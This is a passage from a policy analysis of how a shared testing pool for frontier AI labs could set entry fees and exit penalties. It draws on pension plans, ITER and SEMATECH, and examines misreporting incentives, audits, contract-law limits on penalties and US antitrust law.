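If a plan is short by $200 million, a leaving employer that made 3% of the contributions owes $6 million before any adjustments. The employer normally pays in yearly instalments based on its own past contributions, and the instalments usually stop after 20 years even if some of the debt remains. At $250,000 a year, it would pay only $5 million. The remaining employers would then have to make up the rest, or the plan would remain short of money.

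The charge depends on the plan's investments as well as the employer's behaviour. A fall in the stock market can suddenly make leaving much more expensive, while a fully funded plan may charge nothing. This gives employers a reason to leave while the plan is well funded. A testing pool financed by debt would have a more predictable charge, since the debt would shrink on a known schedule.

Even a very large charge does not always keep a member in. In 2007 the delivery company UPS paid $6.1 billion to leave the Central States pension plan, which covers many lorry drivers. Despite the payment, the plan lost heavily in the financial crisis that followed and later needed a federal rescue of about $36 billion. UPS also remained partly exposed to the plan's troubles after leaving, because it had agreed to make up certain benefits for its own workers if Central States lawfully cut them.

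Withdrawal liability can also discourage employers from joining, because under the five-year method a new employer can become liable for part of a shortfall that arose before it joined. Plans may adopt a "free look", which lets a small new employer leave without charge in its first few years. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of these plans, has also approved arrangements that put new employers in a pool separate from the old debts. These exceptions show that lawmakers and plan managers expected the charge to deter newcomers, but not how many it deterred.

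A testing pool could adopt both ideas. A new lab might pay only for buildings and equipment bought after it joined, and might have a short period in which it could leave for free. The free period would have to be much shorter than in a pension plan, because a lab could test one important model, copy what it learned about the tests and leave within a few months.

### ITER's commitment to pay for construction

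ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. According to Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*, Europe pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six members share the rest equally, which works out at roughly 9% each.

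The ITER agreement has no exit fee, but a member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. If it leaves once the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the cost of decommissioning. Under Article 26, members could give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement had been in force for ten years, which it had by October 2017. Euratom, the host, cannot withdraw at all.

The ban on the host's withdrawal covers a case that the telecom scheme does not, since the telecom operator never pays for leaving. It suits a testing pool whose members cannot easily replace the facility. A ban cannot keep a company in business, so a pool would also need the right to take over the building and staff if the host failed.

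The agreement, published in full with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), requires a unanimous vote to change the total budget or the members' shares of it. This protects each member from having a larger bill imposed on it, but also lets any member veto a budget increase when costs rise. Admitting a new member also requires unanimous approval, so any existing member can keep a newcomer out, however much the newcomer offers to pay.

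None of the seven members has withdrawn, but the exit terms may have had little influence on that. No comparable reactor offers them a better alternative, and leaving would damage relations between governments. Members also contribute partly in equipment and staff, so they can spend much of the money at home. The United States left an earlier stage of the project in the late 1990s, before the present agreement existed, and returned in 2003.

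A member can also fail to pay without leaving. For 2008, the US Congress refused nearly all of the $160 million that the administration had requested for ITER. The US remained a member, and the other members could do little except wait. A testing pool would therefore need a penalty for unpaid dues as well as one for formal withdrawal.

The most useful part of the ITER approach for labs is that it sets each member's share of the construction cost at the start. If a testing facility cost $100 million to build and lab C agreed to pay 26%, C would owe $26 million whether it stayed or left. If C left, the other labs would not have to cover its share of construction, but they would lose its yearly dues for staff and operations. C could therefore still save money by leaving.

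*Article 24* of the agreement lets the members end the project early by common consent, provided that they secure the money for decommissioning. Closing a testing facility would cost far less than dismantling a reactor, but someone would have to destroy or safely transfer the dangerous test material and any copies of the labs' models. Members should pay for this in advance, because few of them may be left to pay when the pool closes.

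### SEMATECH's dues and two-year notice

SEMATECH is the closest of the four cases to a testing pool because its members were competing technology companies. Fourteen American chip and computer companies joined at the start in response to Japanese competition, and the government was expected to contribute $100 million a year. The members paid at least half of the budget and shared information about how to manufacture chips, but still competed on the chips themselves.

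The industry originally proposed that each member contribute 1% of its annual sales, Tech Monitor reported. The minimum was $1 million a year, according to *Federal Research* (1992), a study by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors. That minimum would be more than 1% of sales for any company with sales below $100 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have to pay 5%.

GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member chipmakers, and most said they had not joined mainly because their companies were too small to afford the minimum dues. GAO was unsure whether lower dues would have changed their minds, since non-members could benefit from some of the work without paying. It suggested an associate membership with access to only part of the programme. A testing pool could offer small AI developers something similar, such as access to seminars and some tests without a share in the facility.

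By the late 1990s, if not earlier, SEMATECH members had to give two years' notice before leaving. Motorola was then paying $20 million a year, according to Tech Monitor, so the rule secured about $40 million in further dues from Motorola. It may have been less effective at securing cooperation, because member companies lent SEMATECH about 60% of its technical staff, usually for two years at a time, and a departing company has little reason to send its best engineers.

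LSI Logic and Micron Technology withdrew in 1992. GAO does not give their reasons, but SEMATECH had changed considerably since they joined. It had planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, on a plant for demonstrating new manufacturing methods. In 1989 it moved money towards chipmaking equipment suppliers, and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of the plant's capacity. GAO found that SEMATECH spent $349 million of its $990 million total between 1988 and 1992 on building and running its facilities. Members had committed to an expensive plant before they knew what work they would want to do there, and members of a testing pool could easily do the same.

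Members had also lost their exclusive access to new equipment. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's money could sell it only to members for a year. From 1991, members had only the right to order and receive it first. This helped suppliers compete abroad but gave chipmakers less reason to pay dues.

The members' alternatives had improved at the same time. In 1992 Micron agreed with the Japanese company NEC to supply and market memory chips, and IBM, Intel and Advanced Micro Devices also formed alliances with foreign companies. The Japanese threat was also receding. *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the consortium's own account, says that American industry had regained world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1992. GAO was more cautious that year, expecting the United States only to catch up in equipment while Japanese companies kept lower costs.

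SEMATECH survived the two departures, and government funding probably helped. Micron must have rejoined later, because a notice in the Federal Register (2013) records that it had withdrawn again. A rule permanently excluding former members would have prevented its return.

When GAO considered how the government should decide when to stop funding SEMATECH, SEMATECH officials suggested continuing until one of the largest members left because it no longer received enough benefit. A departure is informative only if members are fairly free to leave. With a very high exit penalty, a testing pool could keep all its members long after its tests had stopped being useful to them.

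Members can also use notice to bargain. Motorola said it would leave in two years unless SEMATECH brought its research closer to Motorola's interests. Tri-State, by contrast, accepts only unconditional notice. Such bargaining is another reason for a testing pool to forbid labs from withdrawing a notice, since a lab that paid a quarter of the budget could otherwise offer to stay in return for easier tests. A lab could still make the same threat in private, so its dues should not give it a say over which tests its own models have to pass.

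## Who would run the scheme and whether the charges would hold up in law

Tri-State's members could take their dispute over exit charges to a federal regulator. A testing pool has no such body, yet the telecom scheme depends on a neutral regulator that knows every player's true outside option. Sakr and colleagues argue that players would not lie about their options, because these depend on market and technological conditions that everyone can observe, and they leave dishonest players to future work. Their argument is weak for frontier labs, because the earlier estimates from public figures put the cost of a month's delay to Anthropic between $58 million and $1.7 billion, and only the company could narrow that range.

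### What a lab gains by misreporting

The earlier examples set each charge at the lowest level that covers the other members' losses. Sakr and colleagues also allow higher charges, with the surplus going to the members who stay, and suggest the midpoint of the workable range. When lab C leaves the main invented pool, the range runs from $24.17 million a year, the others' loss, to $29.17 million, C's whole gain from leaving. At the midpoint, C would pay $26.67 million. When C joins, nobody loses, so the range runs from zero to C's whole gain from joining.

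| | C joins | C leaves |
|---|---|---|
| True outside option | 10 | 45 |
| Charge if C is honest | 2.92 | 26.67 |
| Best false report | 15.83 | 40 |
| Charge after the false report | 0 | 24.17 |
| Saving | 2.92 | 2.5 |

A lab gains by overstating its outside option when it joins and understating it when it leaves. The regulator would turn lab C away if it claimed more than 15.83 on joining, and would block its exit if it claimed less than 40 on leaving. But C could estimate both limits from the formula and what it knows about the other labs.

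If the regulator always charged the minimum, a lab that moved alone would have no reason to lie, because it would pay the others' loss whatever it reported. Two labs that left together would still have a reason to lie, because they split the bill in proportion to their reported gains. In the earlier example where A and B left together, A could report 48 instead of 50 and shift 0.91 of its charge to B. If B also under-reported by 2, their reported gains would no longer cover the losses, and the regulator would block an exit they could afford.

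Labs that stay in the pool can also lie about their outside options. The earlier fix for a chain of exits counts compensation as part of what lab B gets for staying. B's outside option was worth 18, and B was due 2.5 in compensation when lab C left. If B claimed that its outside option was worth 24.17, the regulator would have to give it 7.5 to keep it in the pool, and C would lose everything it gained by leaving.

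A make-whole penalty depends only on what the others lose, so it can be set without information from the leaver. But the others can then profit by exaggerating their losses, and nothing discourages them from doing so. If they inflated their losses by 20%, C would pay 29 and still leave, and they would make a profit of 4.83. If they inflated them by more than about 21%, C would stay and they would keep receiving its dues, which would leave them no worse off. Tri-State's first figure for United Power's exit was more than twice the final charge.

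The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary rule can in general secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. An exit is such a trade, because C buys its release from the others. Someone must therefore be able to check at least one side's figures. The members' losses are the better choice because in the example they equal C's yearly dues, which appear in the host's accounts. An accountant could then subtract any costs the pool saves and any income from a replacement.

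### How audits could make honesty pay

Patanè's audit scheme deals with lies by the host. Every day the host publishes the value of the current group and the amount each service provider adds or would add to it. Providers use these figures to decide whether to join or leave, so the host might profit by distorting them. The audit covers all the published figures, and one false figure triggers the penalty. It does not cover anyone's outside option or members' claimed losses, so applying it to those would extend the scheme.

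If a successful audit also cancels the false gain, the rule given earlier applies: the penalty must be at least (1 − q)/q times the gain. Here q is the chance that an audit takes place and catches the lie. If the pool cannot recover the false gain, the penalty must be at least 1/q times the gain. Suppose lab A overstates its loss from C's exit by 5:

| Chance of an audit | Chance that the audit catches the lie | Smallest penalty, false gain recovered | Smallest penalty, false gain not recovered |
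|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 15 | 20 |
| 25% | 70% | 23.6 | 28.6 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | 70% | 2.1 | 7.1 |

Exits from a testing pool would be rare, so the administrator could audit every one and keep the penalties small. Patanè's calibration also supports frequent audits. The host could gain at most 114 units from a lie on an average day, and an audit cost 22.5. Balancing the cost of audits against the size of the penalties led to audits on 91% of days, with an average penalty of about 11. With audits on 15% of days, the penalty formula gives an average of about 647.

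The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The host cares only about that day's payoff, and an audit never accuses an honest host. The final payments follow the verified figures, whatever the host declared, and somebody can actually collect the penalty. Patanè does not claim that the scheme keeps a host honest over time if audits arrive late or make mistakes. (In a simulation with 10% false alarms and an extra delay of 30 days, the median gain from flexible membership fell from 13.3% to 11.9%, but that measures who took part, not whether the host was honest.)

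An auditor can check invoices, bookings and dues much more easily than what a lab would have earned by launching a month earlier. If an audit had a 5% chance of catching a lab lying about its outside option, the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain from the lie to deter it. A pool would do better to publish a schedule of charges based on its own accounts and let each lab compare those charges with its private outside option. The administrator would then check the accounts, hold the money and settle disputes.

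### Who could collect from a lab that refuses to pay

| Administrator | How it could collect | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Private industry body | Sue under the membership contract, or keep a deposit | Competitors on its board would set a rival's charges |
| Government testing centre | Sue under a contract, or use whatever powers Congress gives it | The government buys AI models and has political aims |
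| Independent non-profit | Sue under the contract, or keep a deposit | It may depend on its largest members' dues |

An industry body modelled on FINRA would lack FINRA's main source of power, because labs can sell models without being members. Even FINRA can struggle to collect fines from former members. In 2011 a US appeals court ruled that it could not sue Fiero Brothers, a brokerage it had expelled, for a $1 million fine. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could at least sue for a contractual debt, as any private creditor can.

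A government centre could be the strongest collector if Congress authorised the charges, but without that authority it could be the weakest. US testing agreements are voluntary, and a federal agency generally needs authority from Congress to impose a charge. Existing law lets agencies charge for services, but a penalty for ceasing to use a service is hard to classify as such a charge. Agencies must also normally pay what they collect into the Treasury, so without a new law the money might never reach the members who had lost out. With such a law, the government could recover an unpaid penalty by deducting it from other federal payments to the lab.

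A non-profit would have the best claim to be disinterested if it met conditions like those in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which include full editorial control and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. An exit penalty could breach the letter's condition that pay must not depend on findings. If a bad result drove a lab out and the testers received more than the fees they lost, they would profit from the result. The penalty should therefore cover only the lost fees, and a separate administrator should calculate it.

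A small non-profit would also struggle to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. With a deposit, the non-profit would already hold the money, and the lab would have to sue to get it back. A standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when it receives specified documents, would have a similar effect. If members are in different countries, the contract could send disputes to arbitration, because courts in more than 170 countries have to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions.

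### When an exit charge is a void penalty

US contract law varies by state, but most states apply a test close to the one in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under that test, the parties may set the damages for a breach in advance if the sum is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. California presumes that the sum is valid in contracts between businesses, so a party that objects must show that the sum was unreasonable when the contract was made.

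English law is more permissive. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis*, decided together in 2015, the UK Supreme Court held that a charge for breach is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that this interest can go beyond compensation. The court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park because the charge kept spaces available for other drivers, even though the operator had lost nothing from the overstay.

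If C owed an exit charge for breaking a promise to stay, the likely results would be:

| Charge | What it is for | US law | English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.17 | The members' loss | Probably enforceable | Probably enforceable |
| 44.17 | The same, plus 20 for harm to the public | Doubtful | Arguable |
| 52.17 | Holding C after a bad test result | Very doubtful | Arguable, but harder |

The extra 20 is a problem in the United States because it represents harm that the members do not suffer. In England, the members could argue that the pool exists to protect the public and that early exits defeat that purpose. They should write the purpose into the contract and record how they arrived at the figure. The penalties for false reports face the same objection, because a charge of 15 for a lie worth 5 is meant to deter lying.

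The contract could instead give each lab a right to leave at a stated price. Leaving would then not be a breach, and the English rule on penalties applies only to breaches. FERC drew the same distinction when it rejected Tri-State's formula. US courts look more closely at the substance of such terms. In 2011 a California appeals court struck down a mobile phone company's early termination fee as an unlawful penalty, but in 2012 Washington's Supreme Court treated an internet provider's fee as the price of a permitted choice. Both cases concerned consumers, whom the law protects more than it would protect a frontier lab. Even so, a price that no lab would rationally pay would still look like a penalty.

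A court can also order the return of a deposit paid in advance. In 1993 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Jamaica, ordered a bank to return a 25% deposit on a failed land sale, less any damages it could prove, because the customary deposit was 10%. A staged deposit that always matched the members' remaining loss would be much safer than a flat deposit of 52.17.

To give labs a stronger reason to stay, the pool could set higher dues and refund part of them after each full year of membership. If C left, it would lose the refund but owe nothing for a breach. A court might still ask whether the lost refund was really a penalty if the dues were far above the cost of the service. Only legislation could reliably support a large charge for harm to the public.

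### How competition law would treat the pool

US competition (antitrust) law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Courts would almost certainly apply this more lenient standard to a shared testing facility.

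The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures, including those that test products and run shared facilities, by their effect on competition rather than treat them as automatically illegal. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), anyone who later wins an antitrust lawsuit over the notified conduct can recover only actual damages instead of three times as much. The venture must also report changes in membership, which the government publishes, as it did when Micron left SEMATECH for the second time. A lab therefore couldn't leave a notified testing pool without its departure becoming public.

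Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that this law seldom helps AI researchers, because urgent work between companies rarely has a formal contract. A testing pool would have one, so the objection is much weaker. But the law does not protect exchanges of price, cost and marketing information that the research does not need, or agreements that restrict how members sell their own products.

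Entry fees could be challenged as a way to exclude rivals. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down the membership rules of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers. A newspaper that competed with a member had to win a vote of the members and pay a share of past dues in that market, unless the competing member waived its objection. For a New York morning paper, the payment was about $1.4 million. A testing pool that charged newcomers for past costs would need to show that the fee reflected what the newcomers received. The legal risk would grow if customers or governments began to require the pool's approval, because a lab could not compete without it. A charge that stopped a lab from moving to a rival pool could raise similar concerns.

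Calculating the fees could itself break the law, because it uses information about each lab's benefits, launch dates and outside options, which competitors should not share. An administrator could collect this information in confidence and publish only the resulting charges, but charges based on the facility's accounts would need far less of it.

The greatest legal risk comes from giving the pool any power to delay a launch. Just Security warns that courts could treat coordinated limits on releases as a restriction of output, which may be illegal whatever its purpose. A month's notice period that kept C bound by the pool's decisions would carry the same risk. The pool could avoid most of this risk by publishing its findings and letting each lab decide when to launch, though its tests would then offer less protection.

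### What the agencies and Congress have done

The US antitrust agencies offer less guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law. According to DLA Piper (2026), the guidelines had included "safety zones" for some collaborations, and the agencies had already withdrawn similar protections for information sharing in healthcare. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, with comments due by 24 April. By August they had issued no guidance on AI security, Just Security reported.

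A senior US official said enforcers need to hear more before judging cooperation on safety, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Officials are less sympathetic to a broad exemption that would let labs slow development together. The Trump administration called that request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

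Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower exemption on 23 July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies exchange information and assistance to evaluate or reduce serious AI risks, such as AI helping with weapons or humans losing control of it. "Assistance" includes hardware, data and staff, so the bill would cover most of a shared testing facility's work.

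To qualify for protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. A pool that also ran ordinary commercial benchmarks might therefore lose protection for that work. Before an agreed delay, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. A general rule allowing the pool to delay launches would probably not meet this requirement, so each delay would need its own notice. The government could still stop joint action that was likely to increase the risks overall.

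The bill does not mention entry fees or exit penalties. It protects the sharing of information and assistance, but not boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, so a fee that kept a rival out could still be challenged.

The bill's progress is unclear. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only its introduction. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) also said the text was reportedly in a defence act, but described AI legislation as unlikely before the end of the year.

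### The arguments over an exemption

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty already prevents useful work. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. They had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that agency guidance cannot bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. It points to cybersecurity, where the agencies approved information sharing in 2014 but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed an exemption the following year. (The article's authors drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.)

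A shared testing scheme could draw private lawsuits. The Straits Times reported that on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint uses the companies' public statements as evidence of an agreement to slow AI. It says this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit concerns the pace of development, not shared testing, but it shows that public talk of cooperation can quickly lead to litigation.

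Opponents fear that an exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers' incentives do not protect the public.

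The experts also disagreed about how far existing law can take safety into account. One thought the ordinary rule of reason was enough. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against a loss of competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. This objection matters most for agreed delays, since a testing facility need not reduce competition between its members' products.

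Some people involved see less need for a new law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Kitson reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption and compared it with airlines' long cooperation on safety.

The case for an exemption is weaker for a pool that only tests models than for one that can delay launches. The Chamber asked its experts about slowing or coordinating releases, and Just Security's main examples are urgent or involve delays. A testing facility would take months to plan, so its founders would have time to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Their request should include the full schedule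 of entry fees and exit penalties, because the department's answer would cover only the conduct they described.
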